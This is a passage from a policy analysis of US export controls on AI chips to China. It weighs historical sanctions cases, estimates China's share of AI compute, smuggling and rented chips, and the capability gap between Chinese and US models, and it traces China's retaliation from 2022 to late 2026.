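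Isolation can weaken an army until its leaders have to use their remaining weapons soon or stop fighting. It can also hurt the people who keep a leader in power, who may then expect larger gains from the war to make up for their losses.

Sand and Freeman see the second kind of pressure in Germany's 1917 decision to resume unrestricted submarine attacks on shipping. German leaders made this decision under British economic warfare, although they knew it would bring the United States into the war. Both Germany and Japan had first tried to negotiate with the countries isolating them, but the isolation tightened the domestic political constraints that helped those talks fail.

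In March 2022 Sand and Freeman warned that sanctions might push Russia to strike Western arms shipments before they reached Ukraine, or conceivably to use nuclear weapons. Russia did neither during the rest of that year, though it claimed four more Ukrainian regions and bombed power stations. Its battlefield defeats were a more obvious cause of that escalation than sanctions were.

All these states were already at war when their enemies isolated them, so waiting could mean losing the war. China in peacetime can wait without losing troops or territory, so the argument applies much less strongly to chip controls imposed now. It would apply more strongly if Washington imposed a new cut-off while China was fighting over Taiwan.

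### Iran and the Soviet bloc

Restrictions have also coincided with the decay of a country's forces without leading it to attack the countries that imposed them. Peace Science Digest uses Iran to illustrate McCormack and Pascoe's model of moderate sanctions. The last shah had equipped Iran with Western weapons, but Western governments cut off supplies after the 1979 revolution. Iraq invaded the following year. Iran turned to poor-quality replacement parts that left many of its machines unusable.

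By the end of the war in 1988, Iran had 12 working helicopters out of an original 500. It ended up with 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war and less than a quarter of the aircraft it had budgeted for. The CIA estimated that by mid-1984 the air force had fewer than 80 fully operational fighters, compared with more than 400 under the shah.

The embargo was only one cause of Iran's military weakness. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, attributes the decline of Iran's air force to the revolution, arms embargoes and eight years of war. Clawson (2000), in *Containing Iran*, finds that Iran acquired far fewer weapons than it announced in the late 1980s and early 1990s, generally because it lacked money. He credits sanctions with reducing Iran's revenue, which is a different mechanism from refusing to sell it weapons.

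Iran attacked ships in the Persian Gulf during these years, and in 1987 and 1988 it clashed with American forces protecting Kuwaiti tankers. Those clashes arose more from the war with Iraq than from any attempt to break the embargo. Iran could not have captured the American factories that made its spare parts, and it was too busy fighting Iraq to start another major war. A target with more options might have reacted differently to an embargo.

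The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is the closest precedent for chip controls in the kind of goods it covered. The United States and its allies used it to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc from the start of the Cold War until 1994. Members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, including computers.

Some restricted technology still reached the Soviet bloc. Its engineers copied IBM computers, and in the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machine tools that American officials said helped it build quieter submarines. The Soviet Union never went to war over CoCom in more than forty years, even though it had little reason to expect that the controls would end. This counts against the idea that denying a rival technology indefinitely must eventually lead to an attack.

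The Soviet Union was also much better placed than Japan to live with an embargo. It had its own oil and, from 1949, nuclear weapons. It traded relatively little with the West, and because the controls dated from the late 1940s, it never suddenly lost technology that its industry depended on. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, had built their systems around American chips before the controls of October 2022. Computers during the Cold War also did not seem to offer the sudden, decisive advantage that some people expect from AI.

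### What statistics can and cannot show

The Japanese and Soviet cases suggest opposite conclusions, so it helps to look at many more cases. Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, combines data from 1971 to 2000 on threatened and imposed sanctions with data on militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses armed force against another. Venteicher finds that violence between two states becomes more likely in the year after one sanctions the other. This pattern is strong after the Cold War, but Venteicher's theory fits the 1970s and 1980s poorly.

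Venteicher's explanation is that the sender cares about the issue. The sender first threatens sanctions because threats are easy to make, then imposes them if the threat fails, and uses force only if the issue is valuable enough. In this account, sanctions precede wars because both come from the same grievance, not because sanctions cause wars.

Lawniczak cites studies that also find that sanctions often precede war, particularly when the sender is a democracy, but he gives almost the opposite reason. In his account, the target sees sanctions as a sign of weakness or lack of commitment, which encourages it to be more aggressive. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so the correlation alone cannot show which is right.

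Sanctions may be correlated with conflict without having any effect on it, because governments tend to impose them where conflict is already likely. Suppose researchers observe 1,000 pairs of states for a year. In 100 pairs, a serious quarrel creates a 20 per cent chance of a militarised dispute, while in the other 900 the chance is 1 per cent. One state sanctions the other in 50 of the quarrelling pairs and 10 of the calm ones, and by assumption the sanctions do not affect the chance of a dispute.

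About 17 per cent of the sanctioned pairs will still have a militarised dispute, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A researcher who ignored the quarrels would report that sanctions multiply the risk by about eight. Good studies adjust for factors such as past disputes and alliances, but they can't fully measure how hostile two governments are in private.

Selection can also hide the danger of harsh sanctions. If senders avoid imposing them on states that seem likely to retaliate, the ones they do impose will look safer than the ones they rejected.

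Even a perfect estimate of this kind would be hard to apply to chips. Venteicher's model ends with the sender using force, but the worry with chip controls is that the target will attack. Comparing sanctions with no sanctions also cannot show whether harsh sanctions are more dangerous than mild ones. Mark Harrison, introducing a study of three centuries of economic warfare, finds few generally accepted answers to some basic questions, including which side benefits as time passes.

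### Ukraine's trade and the threat of sanctions

Economists can derive the likelihood of a particular war from its estimated cost to each side, instead of counting disputes. Mayer and colleagues do this in their model of Russia and Ukraine.

The Swiss National Science Foundation's *How sanctions imposed by third countries could prevent war* traces the underlying idea to Montesquieu, who wrote in 1748 that peace is the natural effect of trade. Most modern studies of trading partners find that trade modestly promotes peace. However, Sand notes in *Desperate Measures* that scholars dispute this finding because states at war often keep trading with each other. Based on historical averages, Mayer and colleagues assume that war cuts trade between the two sides by 85 per cent and their trade with everyone else by 15 per cent.

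Because the fighting takes place in Ukraine, the estimated economic damage is 31 per cent of Ukraine's GDP and only 0.16 per cent of Russia's. In the model, Ukraine's fear of war is therefore important in keeping the peace, so Ukraine's switch from Russian to European suppliers after 2014 made war more likely.

In the model, the chance of peace is 94 per cent by 2021. It rises to 97.5 per cent if Russia faces a credible threat that year that an invasion will bring the sanctions of 2022, and to almost 100 per cent if the threat is the 2024 package. The threat works because Russia would be less able to replace its lost trade during a war.

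If the same sanctions apply whether or not Russia invades, the chance of peace falls slightly, because Russia has less trade left to lose. Mayer and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why the 2014 sanctions, which stayed in place whatever Russia did next, failed to deter the 2022 invasion.

The precise figures deserve little trust, because a single invasion cannot test a model that estimated its probability at 6 per cent. Western leaders also did threaten Russia. Lawniczak notes that President Biden promised a severe economic response in January 2022, a month before the invasion. Moscow may have doubted him, because the European Union depended on Russia for about 40 per cent of its gas. A sender that would suffer badly from its own sanctions may struggle to make the kind of threat that the model supports.

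China's drive for self-reliance resembles Ukraine's decoupling, except that China is the potential attacker. As China makes more of its advanced chips at home, it has less to fear from a threat of sanctions if it attacks Taiwan. Chip controls that speed up this shift therefore weaken a later threat, though chips are only part of what China would lose.

Conditional threats may make war less likely, but they have another drawback if Sand is right about isolation in wartime. When such a threat fails to prevent a war, the sender has to carry it out against a state that is already fighting. That state's leaders may then take greater risks, which would make the war more dangerous.

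### Oil in 1941 and AI chips now

The lesson of 1941 depends on how closely a shortage of chips resembles a shortage of oil.

| | Oil for Japan in 1941 | AI chips for China now |
|---|---|---|
| How soon the shortage bites | Stocks would last 18 to 24 months, or less in a major campaign | Existing chips keep working, but fall behind newer ones |
| Substitutes | Very few | Domestic and weaker foreign chips, rented or smuggled computing power, better algorithms |
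| What force could seize | Oilfields that could meet Japan's import needs | Chip factories that depend on foreign machines, parts and expertise |
| Cost of war | An enemy with about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, but no nuclear weapons | Possible nuclear war |

Unlike oil, chips can be used for years, so an embargo on new chips doesn't set a date by which China's data centres must shut down. But China's share of compute can still fall quickly. Suppose that China and the United States each have 100 units of compute, China can add none, and the United States doubles its stock every year. In three years, China's share of the total falls from a half to a ninth, although all its chips still work. Leaders who care about the balance of power might see that decline as a deadline, much as Tojo saw the decline of Japan's oil reserves.

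Japan had few alternatives to American oil. Ahn cites one historian's estimate that Japan, its colonies and Manchuria produced only 15 per cent of the oil Japan needed in 1938. The Dutch East Indies were the only other convenient source large enough to replace American oil. China has several ways to make up for missing chips without fighting, but harsher controls are meant to close them by restricting chipmaking tools, rented computing power and smuggling. China's chip shortage therefore becomes more like Japan's oil shortage as controls become more severe.

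The oilfields Japan could seize by force were also more useful to an invader than Taiwan's chip plants would be. Japan's army could capture the fields and pump crude even if the Dutch damaged the wells first, although American submarines later sank many of the tankers carrying it home. Chip plants would be harder to use after an invasion because they need a steady supply of foreign equipment and parts.

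Because of nuclear weapons, a war between China and the United States could be far more destructive than the war Japan chose. That should make Beijing more cautious, but Japan's leaders went to war even after their own analysts told them they could not win, because they thought the alternative was ruin. A shortage of AI chips would not stop China's ships or most of its factories, so its leaders have much less reason than Japan's did to see peace as ruinous. They might change their minds if they came to believe that the country with the most compute could soon dictate terms to everyone else.

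## What the controls have done to China's AI capability

Nobody has a full count of the AI chips in China. Researchers estimate the total from customs records, company accounts, court papers and satellite images, and these estimates are the best guide to how severe the controls are in practice.

### China's share of the world's AI chips

Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In its *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records and estimates of Chinese chip production suggest that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. The United States has 72 per cent.

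Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* has a lower figure, just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. It counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers bought. Epoch also estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock. Adding those would bring China to about 8 per cent, so the two estimates are not far apart.

Epoch also reports that the share Chinese companies own has fallen over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share at 15 per cent and the United States' at about 75 per cent. But it covered only the supercomputers in its dataset, so the difference between 15 and 10 per cent does not measure that decline.

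China can buy more chips every year and still end up with a smaller share of the world's new AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. If a country only doubled the computing power it bought each year, its share of the new supply would fall by about a fifth annually.

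Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and it relies increasingly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

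Epoch reached the figure for Huawei by estimating how much memory the company could get from each source. High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck, and Chinese firms have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

| Source of memory | Huawei chips it would support |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese firms can already make | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
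| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory of this kind, Huawei would make about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. This estimate already assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, goes from 30,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

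Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

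These comparisons measure how fast chips do arithmetic, but memory speed often limits how fast a trained model runs. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's instead of 1 per cent. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by linking thousands of them into one system, but its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

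A Huawei executive nonetheless claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch's production figures, or with how much of Huawei's output has depended on foreign parts.

### Smuggled chips

Some chips that Washington bans reach China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

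Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were bound for China, and adjusted the sum for false allegations and undetected cases. It then multiplied the number of dealers inside China by what each might sell in a year. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Some press reports feed into both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch could only place between 10 and 80 per cent.

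Earlier estimates are of a similar order of magnitude. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company, but in the indictment they explicitly identify only $510 million worth as having reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company whose data centres seem to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it imported. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes investigations in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia, none of which has yet established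 where the chips went.

Trade statistics also suggest smuggling, though they don't identify who is responsible. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The best-documented purchases are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Such records confirm that banned chips reach China but provide little help in estimating how many.

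### Rented chips

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. At a quarter, Chinese companies would have a third more compute than the chips inside China provide. The November 2026 rule on remote access may keep the share from reaching a third.

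Outsiders can't easily check this estimate. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers and apparently do not report it to the US government either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses this compute unless it makes providers identify their customers.

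Renting also complicates accusations against particular laboratories. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged on social media in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Even if he is right, the chips were not necessarily smuggled, because until that month American rules generally allowed Chinese firms to rent such chips in other countries.

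### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Despite having so much less compute, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders. Epoch AI tracks the gap with an index of general capability that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured cyber skill, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its results. They did not all compare the same things:

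| Measured by | Models compared | Skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, varying from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, quoted by Clark | Open and closed, 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

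Anyone can download an open model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. The four-month gap between open and closed models does not measure how far China is behind, because a Chinese company can keep its best model closed and an American company can publish one. Commentators often treat "open" and "Chinese" as the same thing because the two open models that AISI names, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are both Chinese.

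The measured gap depends as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of models. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI included unpublished tests and found a gap of eight months. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent in mathematics competitions, close to the American model GPT-5.5. On an unpublished software test, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

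A model can do better on public tests than in practice if its developer tuned it for those tests or if the questions leaked into its training data. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the export rules, so Epoch's similar average is a useful check on its figure.

The gap between two models in cyber skill can differ from the gap in general capability. AISI found that GLM-5.2 came closest to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of 70 narrow cyber tests. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test whose questions could not have been in its training data.

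The gap is also wider on longer cyber tasks. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the British and American institutes had it attack a simulated corporate network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The institutes called these results preliminary, and the tests cover only cyber skill.

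Opinions about Kimi K3's general capability differed widely. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as writing that China had caught up. In one ranking, only the two newest American models scored higher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six.

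Part of this disagreement comes from how people turn scores into months. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on 1 January, a new one scores 120 on 1 July, and a Chinese model scores 115 on 1 August. The Chinese model is seven months behind counting from the last American model it beats, but only one month behind counting from the first American model that beats it. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 115 in mid-May, which makes the gap two and a half months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers fitting a line like this because laboratories release models at irregular intervals.

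The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same, because each month brings more improvement when progress speeds up. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

### What a small gap leaves out

By McCormack and Pascoe's standard, the controls should be judged by comparing China's AI capability with what it would have been with free access to chips. The controls may therefore have worked even if Chinese models are only seven months behind after four years. Epoch's figures start in 2023, so they can't show whether the gap was wider or narrower before the first broad controls.

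A follower also needs less compute than a leader. Chinese developers can read published research and skip approaches that others have already tried. They can also train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does worse on cyber tasks than expected from its general scores. If so, distillation narrows the gap on common tests more than the gap in underlying ability.

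AI developers need chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training the final model. In an invented example, an American company has 100 units of compute, a Chinese company has 25, and each uses 20 to train a model. The two models may be almost equally good. But the American company has 80 units left and the Chinese company has 5, so the American company can run sixteen times as many experiments or serve sixteen times as many users. Tests of the finished models would not show this difference, although it could affect how fast each company improves and how widely its country can use AI.

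There are signs of such a shortage. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot nearly reached the limit of its servers and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Popular American services run short of capacity too, so this incident is only weak evidence. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. A chip shortage would limit revenue, but so would low prices or weak demand.

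A shortage of money may have constrained Chinese AI developers as much as a shortage of chips. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, attributes the scarcity of compute in China to export controls, but cites a Brookings commentary that says tighter financing has also shaped how Chinese developers work. Kyle Chan told Congress that limits on both compute and capital have pushed Chinese firms towards efficient models and practical uses of AI. Stanford figures reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. With less money to spend, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even in an open market. The effects of limited chips and limited money are hard to separate, because investors have less reason to fund a company that can't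 buy the chips it needs.

The size of the cut in China's compute is therefore unknown, and how dangerous the controls are depends on it. Suppose China has 10 units of compute today. If it would have had 20 without the controls, they have cut its compute by half, but if it would have had 12, the cut is only about 17 per cent. In the earlier example in which military power depended most on compute, China would tolerate a cut of up to about 19 per cent, so the larger cut would give it a motive to attack and the smaller one would not.

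### Delay and substitution

People who think the controls have slowed China can point to the price of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI says may be one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. Buyers would not pay that if Huawei offered a good substitute. In Kustra's model, a control works by making the key resource more expensive. Epoch's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them, for at least the next few years. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. The controls directly caused that delay if DeepSeek would otherwise have chosen Nvidia.

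Others argue that the controls have mainly helped China build a replacement. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run some popular models and are starting to train others. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main chip for training its V5 model in 2027.

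Revenue overstates how far the substitution has gone. Engineers who took apart Huawei's top chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei's sales grew partly because it had stockpiled the foreign parts the controls were meant to deny it. Its switch to Chinese parts is only now beginning, and on Epoch's figures it will at first leave Huawei with less memory than it had.

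The two kinds of control also affect Huawei in opposite ways. A ban on selling finished chips to China removes Huawei's strongest competitor, while a ban on selling chipmaking tools limits how much Huawei can produce. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that selling more American chips to China would do little to slow the country's switch to domestic chips, because Huawei already can't meet demand at home and Beijing can reserve customers for it by restricting imports.

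That argument is persuasive for the number of chips Huawei sells today but less so for their quality. Epoch points out that labs with no alternative to Huawei's chips find the faults in its software and help fix them. A chip ban could therefore improve Huawei's products even while the company can't make more of them. Quite possibly, the controls have left China with less compute in 2026 and will leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s.

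Several kinds of data, few of them public, would help show how much of each has happened. If Huawei has a long waiting list for its chips, extra Nvidia sales would mostly add to China's compute, whereas unsold Huawei chips would suggest that the two companies compete for the same buyers. Investment plans that SMIC and CXMT drew up before October 2022 would show how much of their expansion would have happened without the controls. Records of how Chinese laboratories divide their compute between training, experiments and customers would reveal harm from the controls that model tests miss.

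Changes in the rules can also help show what the controls do, though other events often obscure the result. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to resume in July 2025, Chinese orders might have shown whether buyers still preferred it to Huawei's chips, but Beijing then restricted imports. The limits on remote access could be more informative. If rented chips have been keeping Chinese laboratories close to the frontier, their next models should fall further behind as the rental contracts end, unless smuggled or Huawei chips replace the rented ones.

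## How China has answered tighter and looser controls since 2022

China has answered American restrictions with measures ranging from a legal complaint to export controls that left a Ford factory without magnets. Some of the American steps in this table did not involve chips, but Beijing answered them with the same tools.

| US step | Chinese answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools | Complaint to the World Trade Organization, 12 December | About 2 months |
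| 17 October 2023: wider chip controls | Export licences for graphite, announced 20 October | 3 days |
| 2 December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, 3 December | 1 day |
| 2 April 2025: tariffs on nearly all trading partners | Export licences for seven rare earths, 4 April | 2 days |
| 29 September 2025: "affiliates rule" extending restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Much wider rare earth controls, 9 October | 10 days |
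| By June 2026: more Chinese firms on a Pentagon blacklist | Ban on sensitive exports to ten US firms, 22 June | Not clear |
| July 2026: limits on foreign-made robots | Export licences for advanced humanoid robots, announced 30 November | About 4 months |
| 16 November 2026: limits on chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms | Threat of countermeasures, 17 November | 1 day, but no measure by 2 December |

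### From a complaint to a ban

The October 2022 rule probably did more than any other to cut China's access to AI chips, yet China gave one of its weakest responses, a World Trade Organization case. Such a case takes years and does the other side almost no harm in the meantime.

Beijing went further in 2023. In May it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In July it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, would require licences, and in October it did the same for graphite. Licensing let officials delay or refuse particular shipments while most trade continued.

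The December 2024 ban was harsher because it stopped sales to one country outright. China's new regulations on goods with both civilian and military uses had taken effect only two days earlier, so China's earlier responses may have been milder partly because it lacked the legal tools.

The ban did not stop Washington from tightening its controls. The following month BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to limit chip sales to most of the world. The next administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce it, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Washington's decision to issue the rule is weak evidence of how much the ban hurt, because the Biden administration had only days left in office and would not have to deal with the consequences.

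### Rare earths and the truce

In April 2025 Beijing took a stronger measure and began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements, some of which go into the permanent magnets used in car motors and missiles. China makes more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earth magnets, according to Tech Times (2026). A Ford plant in Chicago stopped production for lack of magnets, according to a BBC report cited in HotNews.ro's *Telefoane, mașini sau baterii. Cum poate strangula China economiile occidentale*, and Ford still had supply problems after China eased the controls in November. The shortage helped push Washington to retreat in the trade war and led to the July bargain over chip-design software.

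But Beijing was responding to tariffs. Washington did not stop sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, until later that month. The most damaging retaliation of the period therefore shows what China can do but not how it reacts to chip controls.

The affiliates rule of September 2025 is better evidence, because it was an export control. It closed a gap that had let blacklisted companies buy through their subsidiaries, and it cut China off from far fewer AI chips than the October 2022 rule had. Beijing nonetheless answered with its widest controls so far. They copied the reach of America's foreign direct product rule and would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence even for goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

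Both governments suspended these measures after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea* reports that China paused its rare earth controls for a year, while the United States halved a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. China's access to Nvidia chips stayed unresolved. In October 2026 the two sides extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

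One analyst told Macao News that the outcome vindicated a Chinese policy of "never striking first but always striking back". The table fits that description, as would any table that starts from American steps. It leaves out American steps that China did not answer, and it cannot show whether Beijing would have introduced some of its controls anyway.

China's retaliation has been easier to reverse formally than in practice. Heidi Crebo-Rediker of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Tech Times, says that Beijing never fully lifted its controls on heavy rare earths and magnets. It also suspended its minerals ban rather than repealing it, so the ban will return automatically unless Beijing extends the suspension. VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster, quotes the China specialist Bonnie Glaser as saying that general licensing and a separate ban on exports for US military use continue.

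China's mineral controls also weaken its leverage over time, because they give American firms a reason to find other suppliers, just as chip controls did for Chinese firms. The US government has invested in two American rare earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, and in February 2026 launched a $12 billion programme to stockpile critical materials. New mines and processing plants take years to build, so China's advantage is safe for now.

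### Smaller answers during the truce

Retaliation continued under the truce, but the truce kept both sides' strongest measures out of use. In June 2026 China answered the Pentagon's expanded blacklist by banning exports of *dual-use* items (goods with civilian and military uses) to ten American companies and barring government agencies from buying from 46 others. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic. But the ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, so Beijing was also targeting American efforts to escape its mineral controls.

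In August Beijing answered restrictions from the US telecoms regulator and the Department of Homeland Security. According to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026), China tightened controls on drone parts bound for the United States, placed six American entities on a countermeasure list and opened a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers. The commerce ministry called these measures "generally restrained" and promised further measures if Washington added new restrictions.

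Beijing has also made it riskier for companies to obey foreign controls. Since April 2026 it has issued six decrees on how firms with operations in China do business. Some allow the government to seize the Chinese assets of multinationals that comply with certain foreign export rules, according to The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. The commerce ministry calls the decrees defensive and says they target no particular country. Beijing could still punish a chip supplier for refusing a sale that would bring US penalties.

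### After the rule of November 2026

The November 2026 rule restricted AI much more seriously than anything else Washington did during the truce. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule would leave everyone in China with less advanced compute and probably affect the timing of Tencent's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

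The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen two days later, and the Chinese account of their talks did not mention chip controls. On 24 November the ministry extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban from 27 November to 27 January 2027.

That extension is telling because Beijing could have retaliated just by letting the pause lapse, without announcing anything new, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) points out. Instead, it renewed the pause three days early.

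Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told the newspaper that China was being patient while the United States decided what to do, and that it still had many options. Xi also has reason to avoid a crisis before the Communist Party congress due in 2027. Chinese officials may hope that Trump will restrain the agencies behind the rule. Trump had just helped to bring back Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, as Nvidia's chief executive. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted by NDTV, calls Trump "Xi's best option" and thinks that new rare earth controls would destroy the truce.

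It is too early to conclude that China will accept the rule. Companies that already rent chips to Chinese customers have ninety days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. Both the truce and the minerals pause are due to end before then. If BIS approves most applications, China will have little to retaliate against. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure goes further.

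Relations worsened in the days after the extension. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double the rate if talks collapsed. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* describes the planned tariff as in line with an earlier agreement. On 30 November China announced that exports of advanced humanoid robots would need licences from 29 December.

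The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) presents China's robot export licences as a reply to the limits the United States placed on robots in July. However, the licences apply to sales anywhere in the world, and Chinese companies were the first to suffer. Shares in the robot maker Unitree fell by as much as 9.2 per cent. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University sees the licences as part of a systematic effort to control technologies in which Chinese firms play a key role. If he is right, China might have introduced them even without the American limits.

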